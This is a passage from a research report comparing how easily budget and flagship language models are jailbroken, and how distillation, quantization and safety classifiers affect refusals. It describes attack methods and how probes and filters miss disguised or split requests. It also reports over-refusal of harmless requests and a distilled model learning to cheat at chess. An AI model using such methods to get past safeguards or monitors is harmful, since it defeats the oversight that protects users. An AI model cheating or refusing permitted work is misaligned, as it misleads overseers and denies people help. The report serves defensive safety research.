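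Some studies find no consistent relationship between model size and jailbreak robustness. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised attacks separately against each open model and found that they succeeded most often against mid-sized models in the Qwen2.5 (14B), Qwen3.5 (9B) and Gemma (12B) families. Across eleven models of similar size (6B to 9B), success rates ranged from 50% to 75%, so developers' choices made a large difference even with size nearly fixed. Niloy and Rahaman found that larger models tended to resist jailbreaks better, but with only seven models the trend was not statistically significant.

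The type of attack explains much of the disagreement. Larger models tend to resist direct requests and fixed templates better, at least when the smallest models in the comparison are very small. This advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses against attacks that an algorithm or another model tailors to the target. Pal likewise notes that the results show an effect only for template attacks on small models.

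### What safety training does at a given size

The oldest of these experiments suggested that model size affects robustness mainly in combination with safety training. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), people attacked models with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while three other kinds, including a plain model without safety training, showed no such trend. Three sizes are too few to establish a pattern, but later work supports the idea.

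Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, because it is obvious when an attack has made a classifier give the wrong answer. They counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it already made would not count as successful attacks.

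Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more resistant to attacks. On film reviews, an attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the 12B model. But on spam, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool. Among safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, refusals of harmful requests under attack became steadily more reliable as model size increased.

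The team then tried adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added the attacked examples with the correct answers to its training data, and trained it further. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total because each round uses more on a large model.

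This result is encouraging for a provider deciding how much to spend on a budget tier. A small model needs more examples of attacks than a large one, but making it robust costs less overall. The provider may also already have many of the examples from its work on the flagship. The cost of adversarial training is therefore a weak excuse for a budget model that is much easier to jailbreak than the flagship, at least against attacks the provider knows about.

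Small models are less able than large ones to resist unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist hostile text at the end of a prompt, then moved the text to shortly before the end. The larger models kept most of the resistance they had learned, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, the training did not carry over reliably for any model.

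At every model size tested, doubling computing power helped attackers more than defenders. This gap shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage with very large models, which would favour flagships over budget models. That prediction is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12B parameters.

How a developer trains a model can matter more than size. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran the same attacks on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and on an 8B model, Tülu 3, at three points in its training after the initial phase on general text. Attackers had up to ten tries at each request, and these are the percentages of requests on which they succeeded:

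| Model | Templates | Rewriting by another model | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 98 | 97 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 94 | 97 | 73 |
| Tülu 3, 8B, after learning from example answers | 50 | 42 | 31 |
| Tülu 3, 8B, after learning from preferences | 67 | 75 | 52 |
| Tülu 3, 8B, final version | 90 | 79 | 54 |

Increasing the size of Qwen from 0.5B to 7B lowered the success rate of template jailbreaks by five points. In Tülu 3, which stayed the same size, the rate rose by 40 points between the first training stage in the table and the finished model. The later stages made the model better at pleasing users and at tasks with checkable answers, but weakened its refusals. Wang and colleagues found a similar increase in MiniCPM, a 2B model whose average attack success rate rose from 42% to 61% after an extra stage of preference training.

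Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a 4B model with additional safety training, rewriting attacks worked 75% of the time, down from 98% on the ordinary version, but suffix searches worked 67% of the time, up from 36%. Its developers had trained it on attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the odd strings of characters that suffix searches produce.

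The table also helps explain why these results differ from Pal's, in which the 7B Qwen model did 20 points better than the 0.5B one on templates. Pal made one attempt per request. An attacker who succeeds half the time will nearly always get through in ten attempts, so the gap closes. Repeated attempts hide much of the difference between two models unless both resist most single attempts, as current commercial models do.

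### What an attack costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues were mainly interested in the computing power an attacker needs. They estimate the cost of processing a text as

*C* ≈ 2*NL*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the length in tokens. Reaching a 50% success rate by suffix search took 20 times as much computation on the 7B Qwen model as on the 0.5B one. With templates it took only 2.8 times as much.

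The twentyfold figure overstates the protection from model size, because most of it follows from the formula. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes about 15 times as much compute, while the number of steps needed grew by perhaps a third. An attacker can also avoid most of that compute by searching on a small open model and trying the result on a larger one. In the team's test, suffixes found on the 0.5B model worked on a newer 8B model for 15% of requests.

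People who attack a commercial model pay the provider's price per token, which makes budget models more exposed. At December 2026 list prices, one attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra costs as much as 80 attempts of the same length on GPT-6 Luna. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time on either model and attempts are independent, the price of one Astra attempt buys a 1% chance of success on Astra or a 55% chance on Luna. Account reviews limit how many attempts an attacker can make, but a budget model still needs to resist each attempt much better than the flagship to be as expensive to break.

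### How ability helps and hurts

A more capable model has a better chance of recognising what a disguised request is asking for. Pal looked for evidence of this in two models by measuring the separation between their internal signals for refusing and complying. In Phi-3.5-mini, the distance between the signals was 6.8 times their typical spread on plain requests and 4.0 times when templates disguised the requests. In the 0.5B Qwen model, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, making the signals almost indistinguishable. This fits the idea that disguising a request removes a weak model's ability to identify what it should refuse. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from only two models of very different sizes, and the difference may be due more to Microsoft's training of Phi than to size.

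Better understanding can also make a model easier to jailbreak, because many attacks rely on the target following complicated instructions, reading a cipher or keeping track of a story over several messages. If a model can't do that, the attack fails regardless of how safe the model is. Wang and colleagues found that the 0.5B version of MobiLlama answered 53% of harmful questions when asked directly, but only 1% when an attacker led up to the same questions gradually over a conversation. They also scored how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal. The models that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant replies, which suggests they had lost track of the request.

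The same study found that small models were hard to jailbreak in languages with little training data because they barely understood those languages. Large models are often vulnerable in such languages because they understand them well enough to answer but have had little safety training in them. There may be a similar effect in the DeepSeek series, where jailbreaks that drew key words as pictures worked more often on the 32B model than on the 1.5B one.

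Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, is the standard example of an attack that exploits a model's abilities, in this case the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. According to Howe and colleagues, attacks of this kind are often more successful on larger models that accept longer prompts, and success rises with the length of the prompt. They add that nobody has fully separated the effect of more examples from the possibility that models built for long prompts are more vulnerable.

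Commercial budget models have probably lost most of this accidental protection, because Haiku and Luna are far more capable than MobiLlama and can follow long instructions and work through multi-step tasks.

Low ability limits the harm when an attack succeeds. When Wang and colleagues asked one small model how to hurt someone, it repeated the same generic phrase about a sharp object. The weakest model families repeated themselves in much of their harmful output, while the two larger models gave varied and more coherent answers. An attack success rate counts both kinds of answer as equal failures. The difference matters less for harassment or spam, which any fluent model can write.

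### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lets a model use more computation when it answers, without making the model larger. The model can restate a disguised request, work out what the user wants and compare that with its rules before it writes anything the user sees. A small model that reasons at length might therefore make up for some of the judgement it lacks when it answers immediately.

In early 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and its budget counterpart, o1-mini, resist attacks better when given more computation for reasoning, with no extra training against the attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased. There were important exceptions, and longer reasoning can't help much when the rules leave it unclear whether a request is allowed.

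In 2025 Gray Swan ran a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 agents built on leading models. Zou and colleagues reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and that nearly every agent broke most of the tested policies within 10 to 100 tries. They found only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its size, capability or the computation it spent on reasoning.

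The two findings are compatible. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in one model at a time, so they could measure its effect on that model. The competition compared models from several companies, whose training differed in many ways, and those differences could easily outweigh the effect of reasoning. People also adjust their attacks when a model's reasoning defeats the first one. More reasoning is likely to make a given budget model somewhat safer, but a model that reasons isn't necessarily safer than a different model that doesn't.

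Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. One method feeds a model text that imitates its own reasoning and ends in a decision to comply. In the DeepSeek series, the method's success rate rose from 36% to 52% as model size increased. A separate evaluation that Wu and colleagues cite found that DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the series, wrote more harmful content in its reasoning than in its final answers. A provider that shows users the reasoning therefore has to protect it as well as the answers.

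The effect of reasoning also varied between models and tasks in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Pal left reasoning on for both Gemini models because it was the default, so the models' scores may not apply to customers who turn it down to save money.

### Two runs of the same recipe

Comparing two model sizes also means comparing two training runs, each affected by chance. Training starts from random values and presents the data in random order, and a developer normally releases only one model of each size. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by keeping model size fixed at 1 billion parameters.

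The researchers started with 25 data recipes, each a different way of selecting and filtering training text. For each recipe, they took three models that differed only in the random seed of the initial training run. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers measured the correlation between how often each prompt worked on one model and how often it worked on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models broke on the same prompts to the same degree.

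| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The initial training run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A second run on identical data produced a model with noticeably different weak spots, almost as different as if the data had changed too. Reusing the same seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, because tiny variations in how graphics chips carry out calculations add up over a long run. The best attack template for one model was also the best for another run of the same recipe in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% when the two models shared the run and differed only in the order of their safety training.

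The models differed in which prompts worked best, but strong attacks still carried over well. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe. A provider that finds a serious jailbreak in its flagship should therefore expect it to threaten the budget model as well. But blocking the flagship's worst prompts isn't enough, because a budget model from a separate run is likely to have a different worst prompt.

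A model's overall jailbreak rate also varies by chance. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the initial run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. This implies a standard error of nearly 5 points (3.4 × √2) when comparing two models, before counting any error from a limited number of prompts. With only one model per recipe, the researchers would have ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time.

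If larger models vary by a similar amount, many published gaps between sizes are too small to interpret. The 58-point gap between Pal's smallest and largest Qwen models is far too large to be due to chance, and the 12-point gap between the two small Llamas probably is too large as well. Chance could explain the 4-point gap between Gemini Flash and Pro. Confidence intervals based on the number of prompts don't account for this kind of chance variation, because they describe only the particular models tested.

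The figure may not hold for flagship models, because the models tested were small and were often jailbroken, and rates near zero have less room to vary. Training two 70B models just to compare their jailbreak rates would be very expensive, so nobody knows how the variation changes at flagship size. Chance differences between training runs also make no difference to a customer choosing between two finished products, since a budget model that turned out badly is a worse product whatever the cause, but they matter for predicting the next version, which may come from a new run.

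### What size alone predicts

Without other information, a model much smaller than its sibling will probably do somewhat worse on direct harmful requests and well-known jailbreak templates. This is most likely when the size difference is tenfold or more, both models are from the same generation, and both had proper safety training. Size is a poor guide when comparing a 7B model with a 14B one. For attackers who adapt to the model, study results conflict on whether larger models are safer.

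Direct evidence should also quickly override this expectation. A change in training moved Tülu 3's results by 40 points with no change in size, and Haiku improved more over a year of work than its tier could explain. Customers also can't apply a size trend precisely, because commercial providers keep their models' sizes secret. A model that costs 80 times as much as another doesn't necessarily have 80 times as many parameters, since prices also reflect efficiency, demand and profit.

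Providers have the least excuse for using model size to judge robustness, because they have both models and can run the same adaptive attacks on each at the reasoning settings customers use. The open-model experiments suggest that training could usually reduce a large gap found in such a test, and that a small gap could be due to chance.

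## What distillation and compression do to refusals

A provider can make a budget model from a larger one by training a small model to imitate it, storing its parameters less precisely, or cutting parts of it out. All three methods are meant to keep most of the original's ability at a lower running cost, but the resulting model can lose some of the original's refusals even if it keeps the ability. How many it loses depends heavily on the training that follows.

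### How a provider makes a cheaper model

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Google's report on a family of open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the penalty that training minimises, summed over the training text:

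−Σₓ *P*_T(*x* | *c*) log *P*_S(*x* | *c*)

Here *c* is the text so far, *x* runs over the possible next tokens, and *P*_T and *P*_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The penalty is large when the teacher gives a token a high probability and the student gives it a low one. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the teacher gives the refusal token 90%. The penalty is 2.08 if the student gives that token 10%, and falls to its minimum of 0.33 if the student matches the teacher.

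Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's text instead. The student learns less from each example, because the text shows only the tokens the teacher produced, not how likely the alternatives were.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every parameter to one of 16 values and takes about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit version. Pruning removes parameters, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little.

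### What the providers have disclosed

Google has been the most open of the three. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that models of Flash size and smaller use distillation, as the Gemini 1.5 series did. To save storage, Google keeps the teacher's probabilities for only a limited number of tokens at each step. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that the company can distil Flash from Pro-sized models and that it also has internal models not necessarily meant for release. Flash's teacher may therefore not be the Pro model that customers can buy.

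Google has said less about recent versions. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which could mean distillation or something else. The article *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* lists that model's training methods as undisclosed.

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic and OpenAI distil Haiku and Luna. According to InfoQ (2025), Haiku 4.5's training data included data that Anthropic generated internally, and some of it may have come from larger Claude models. Both companies have offered distillation to customers. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the data for training Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI gave developers free training tokens for GPT-4o mini to get them started with distillation. These services don't show how the companies made their own small models. It is also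 not known whether any of the three providers quantizes or prunes its budget tier.

### Distilling on harmless examples

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger model from the same family into each of three student models that already had safety training. They trained the students on a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, giving equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them.

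The team trained each student in two formats. The chat format includes the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, and the plain format leaves them out. These are the percentages of harmful requests from HarmBench that succeeded, with every model tested in the chat format:

| Student | Teacher | Before | After, chat format | After, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
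| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate rose from 16% to 51% after training in the chat format. The plain format did less damage, but it also improved the students' instruction-following less.

The teacher is probably not the main cause. When the team trained Qwen on the same data in the chat format without a teacher, its HarmBench rate was 31.9%, slightly worse than with one. Both runs involved further training on examples in which the right response is nearly always to help.

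Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mostly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that the combination of student and teacher formats matters. Llama's rate was only 13.4% when the student used the chat format and the teacher used the plain one.

### Distilling refusals

Adding refusals to the training data can make a model less safe, even though it seems the obvious remedy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on those replies, again with LoRA, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts.

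Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B after they were trained on o1-mini's replies. It also rose for Llama 3 8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, but that increase could be chance.

One likely cause is the kind of refusal in the data. By an automatic judge's estimate, a third of o1-mini's replies were careful answers close to the boundary of what is safe, such as a discussion of controversial history, rather than flat refusals. A large model can give such answers safely, but a small one may learn only to engage with such prompts. Removing these replies from the data reduced the harm and left two of the models safer than before training, though mathematical ability still suffered. Zhang and colleagues also blame forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned earlier.

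### Why disguised requests are harder to copy

The distillation penalty adds up over the training text, so the teacher's handling of jailbreaks affects the student only if that text contains jailbreaks. Suppose that 1% of a million training prompts are harmful and that 1% of those are disguised. The training set then contains 9,900 plain harmful requests and 100 disguised ones. The student can achieve a very low penalty by learning to refuse prompts that contain obviously dangerous wording. On plain requests it will look just like its teacher, which may have refused for a better reason, because it inferred what the user wanted. The two models respond differently when a jailbreak removes the obvious wording.

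An experiment with hidden triggers supports the point that rare behaviour is easily lost. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger, which they did almost perfectly. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could pick up considerably more. A provider that owns both models can use the probabilities, which gives it an advantage over an outsider who copies a flagship through its public service.

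The provider can also put attacks into the training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this adversarial distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher on both attacked and ordinary prompts. But Zhang and colleagues' student models had trained on thousands of jailbreak prompts and still became less safe. Including attacks is probably necessary, but a small model also has to be able to learn the right lesson from the replies.

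### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

Some developers train students on the reasoning that a teacher writes before it answers. This method produced the DeepSeek series, in which larger students were sometimes easier to jailbreak. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six pairs of models before and after distillation, using risky questions in Chinese. The distilled models generally refused less often and gave fewer responsible answers. Most also gave fewer harmful replies, although two Qwen models with 14B and 32B parameters got worse. The highest harmful rate was 17.8% before distillation and 7.6% after it. So a fall in refusals alone doesn't prove that distillation made a model more dangerous.

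The student may also learn to imitate the teacher's reasoning without learning the judgement behind it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model largely settled whether to refuse in its opening sentence, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually as it reasoned. The paper suggests distillation as one possible reason, since a student that imitates finished reasoning doesn't have to work out which steps lead to a good decision. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so this remains a hypothesis.

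### Rounding the parameters

Quantization rounds a model's weights without training it on new examples, and it can make the model refuse more or less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3B to 4B parameters with their 4-bit copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

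Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction, but only when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it. It then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), however, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B complied with 44.1% of 426 harmful requests, compared with 35.9% at full precision, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

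Kaya tested whether any errors as large as the rounding errors would have had these effects. Random errors of that size shifted the results slightly in both directions and averaged out near zero, while reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the effect. The outcome therefore depends on exactly how a method rounds a given model. A different 4-bit format did not change the results for Llama or Qwen2.5, so the number of bits is a poor guide to safety.

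Ordinary quality checks can also miss the change. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error, Llama predicted normal text almost as well as before, but its jailbreak compliance rate had already dropped by 5.8 points. However, 8-bit copies gave a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while their overall rates stayed about the same, so a few changed answers are weak evidence of a safety problem.

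*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds mixed results for rounding a finished model. It finds more consistently bad results for quantization-aware training, in which developers keep training the model while simulating the lower precision. The further training may be part of the reason, as it was in the distillation experiments. The review also reports that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. There is less evidence on pruning, but Pal cites a study that found quantization usually keeps refusals closer to the original model's than pruning does.

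### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a teacher model can sometimes pass on traits to a student through data that seem unrelated to them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts their best-known example, in which a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. The effect occurred when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

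In later experiments, more worrying traits passed between copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, then trained student models on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a case closer to a safety failure. They trained teachers to give harmful advice, had them answer harmless prompts, and filtered out any bad answers. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before distillation. Training it on the teachers' text raised this to 58%, and training it to match their probabilities raised it to 72%. The rate reached 67% even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it. When the prompts were mathematics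 problems, the rates were lower, at 25% to 32%.

The effect is far weaker between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs where teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between two sizes of Pythia, it happened in 18% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 1.9 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

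Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters, and that it mostly disappeared when the system message differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did observe it when they trained all parameters, though in a model with only 160 million.

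The size result matters most for budget tiers. A flagship and its provider's budget model probably differ in size, so hidden traits are less likely to pass between them than between successive versions of one model. This is also a reason not to expect a flagship's good behaviour to pass invisibly to a smaller student. Budathoki and colleagues used safety-trained teachers, and the students still refused less often after distillation.

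### Safety training after distillation

A provider can repair much of the damage with separate safety training. Askin and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, distilling an aligned teacher into misaligned students, and the students returned to nearly the original model's level of alignment. Harmful teachers had passed on only part of their behaviour, so restoring alignment was easier than removing it, possibly because the models had already had extensive safety training.

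How developers write the safety examples makes a large difference. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), carefully designed examples of safe reasoning lowered attack success more than examples copied directly from a teacher model did, in all four models tested. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training a distilled DeepSeek model on another model's safety data improved its safety by 25.3% but made it worse at reasoning. *ThinkSafe* therefore has a model write its own safety examples, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model rewrite existing examples in its own style. Both methods are meant to teach refusals while changing as little else as possible.

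Careless safety training produces over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a distilled 7B model on requests whose harmful aim the model had to piece together from fragments. Both were safer than the original but still handled explicitly harmful requests better than those whose harm they had to infer. They also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original. A budget model that refused harmless requests that often would be nearly useless for customer service.

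Distillation does not necessarily ruin a model's refusals. Google made Gemma 2 2B by distillation and then gave it safety training, and it started out with the lowest attack success rates of the three student models in both Budathoki's HarmBench test and Zhang's jailbreak test. Its refusals weakened when researchers trained it further. Even without that further training, a 4-bit copy was among the easiest models to jailbreak in Pal's tests.

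A budget model can even end up safer than its flagship in some respects, as GPT-4o mini did against planted instructions.

### From open models to commercial tiers

These experiments show what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much weaker Flash, Haiku or Luna is than its flagship. Budathoki and colleagues trained on four consumer graphics cards, while Google used 512 specialised chips to train Gemma 2 2B. Budathoki's team also stopped after distillation, whereas a commercial provider normally adds safety training and tests the model before release. The provider can also include its own red-teamers' attacks in the training data.

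The closest commercial check is Pal's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google says it distilled, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four-point gap between them under template jailbreaks could be due to chance. If distillation had reduced Flash's robustness as much as it did for some of the open student models, the gap should have been much larger.

The open-model results apply more directly to customers who distil a commercial model themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers and reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, using prompts the customer supplies. A company's prompts about invoices or insurance claims will contain few jailbreaks, much like the harmless data that weakened the open student models. Google may add safeguards, but its published safety scores for Flash apply to the model before this training, so the customer should repeat the refusal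 and jailbreak tests on the distilled model.

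## The running cost of safety filters on a cheap model

A safety filter that checks every exchange takes a larger share of a budget model's revenue than of a flagship's, which could tempt a provider to leave it off. Whether low margins justify lighter protection depends on what the filter costs, and Anthropic has published enough detail for a rough estimate.

### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translates and rewords these examples, wraps them in known jailbreaks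 and adds new attacks written by a model. It also includes ordinary harmless text so that the filters learn not to block it. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

The two filters are small language models trained on the examples. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't take back what the user has already seen, so the filter has to react early. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in about 1.2% of cases.

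According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, filters built from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku cut the success rate of chemical weapons jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet.

In the better-known result from the same research, attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Its record is therefore weak evidence that the practical version resists such attacks, and Anthropic has since mentioned a bug bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

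### The same filters on a cheaper model

The 23.7% is an estimate from list prices, so it is easy to check. In a sample of traffic from the Claude.ai website, Sharma and colleagues found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange. At Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that exchange cost 6.7 cents. The two filters together read all 19,930 tokens and wrote almost nothing, which cost 1.6 cents at Haiku's price of $0.80 for input and $4 for output. The ratio is just under 24%, consistent with the published figure.

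If the same filters had guarded Haiku 3.5, the exchange would have cost 1.8 cents and the filters would still have cost 1.6, an overhead of 89%. List prices include profit, so the true ratio may differ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, similarly estimates that using a model to check every exchange could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the one it guards. In early 2025, low margins were a serious argument against putting these filters on a budget model.

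### A cheap check before the full one

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a much cheaper system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but they first had to fix a weakness. Attackers had learned to split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in a code that made no sense without the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but cost 50% more to run.

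The team then added a smaller filter in front, which checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to the full filter. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a check by the full filter, so the small filter can be oversensitive without annoying users. But because it ran on every exchange, it still accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

The final version replaces the small filter with a probe, the simplest kind of activation classifier. As the main model writes, it produces a long list of internal values, *a*, for each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, *w*, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

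*P*(harm) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *b* is a learned constant and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the internal values, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

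On a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a full filter built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combined both scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. These are the results for the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
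| One filter for both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then full filter | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the second design, and the saving relative to the 2025 design is about 29-fold. Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since just updating the full filter cut its cost to a third.

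The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence that the final design is harder to break. Its jailbreak rate rests on a single success in about 198,000 queries. If the final design were no better than the 2025 design, so few successes would still occur about one time in seven. Anthropic had also changed some of the target questions and the rewards between campaigns. Even so, the final design costs 29 times less and looks at least as strong, which is a large improvement.

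### Probes on Gemini Flash

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a budget model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts that asked for help with hacking. Their main score is a weighted error rate that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash prompted to act as the filter scored 2.04%, their chosen probe 2.64% and the cheaper Flash-Lite 3.71%. A cascade that ran Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the probe clearly performed well for its very low cost.

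Disguised requests were harder to detect. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Simple probes that averaged their score over a whole prompt missed 99% of attacks buried in very long texts, although better designs mostly solved that problem. A probe's misses matter more in a cascade, because an attack that it scores as clearly harmless never reaches the full filter. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

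Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini models in public use. They do not say which tiers have them.

### What a filter adds to each price

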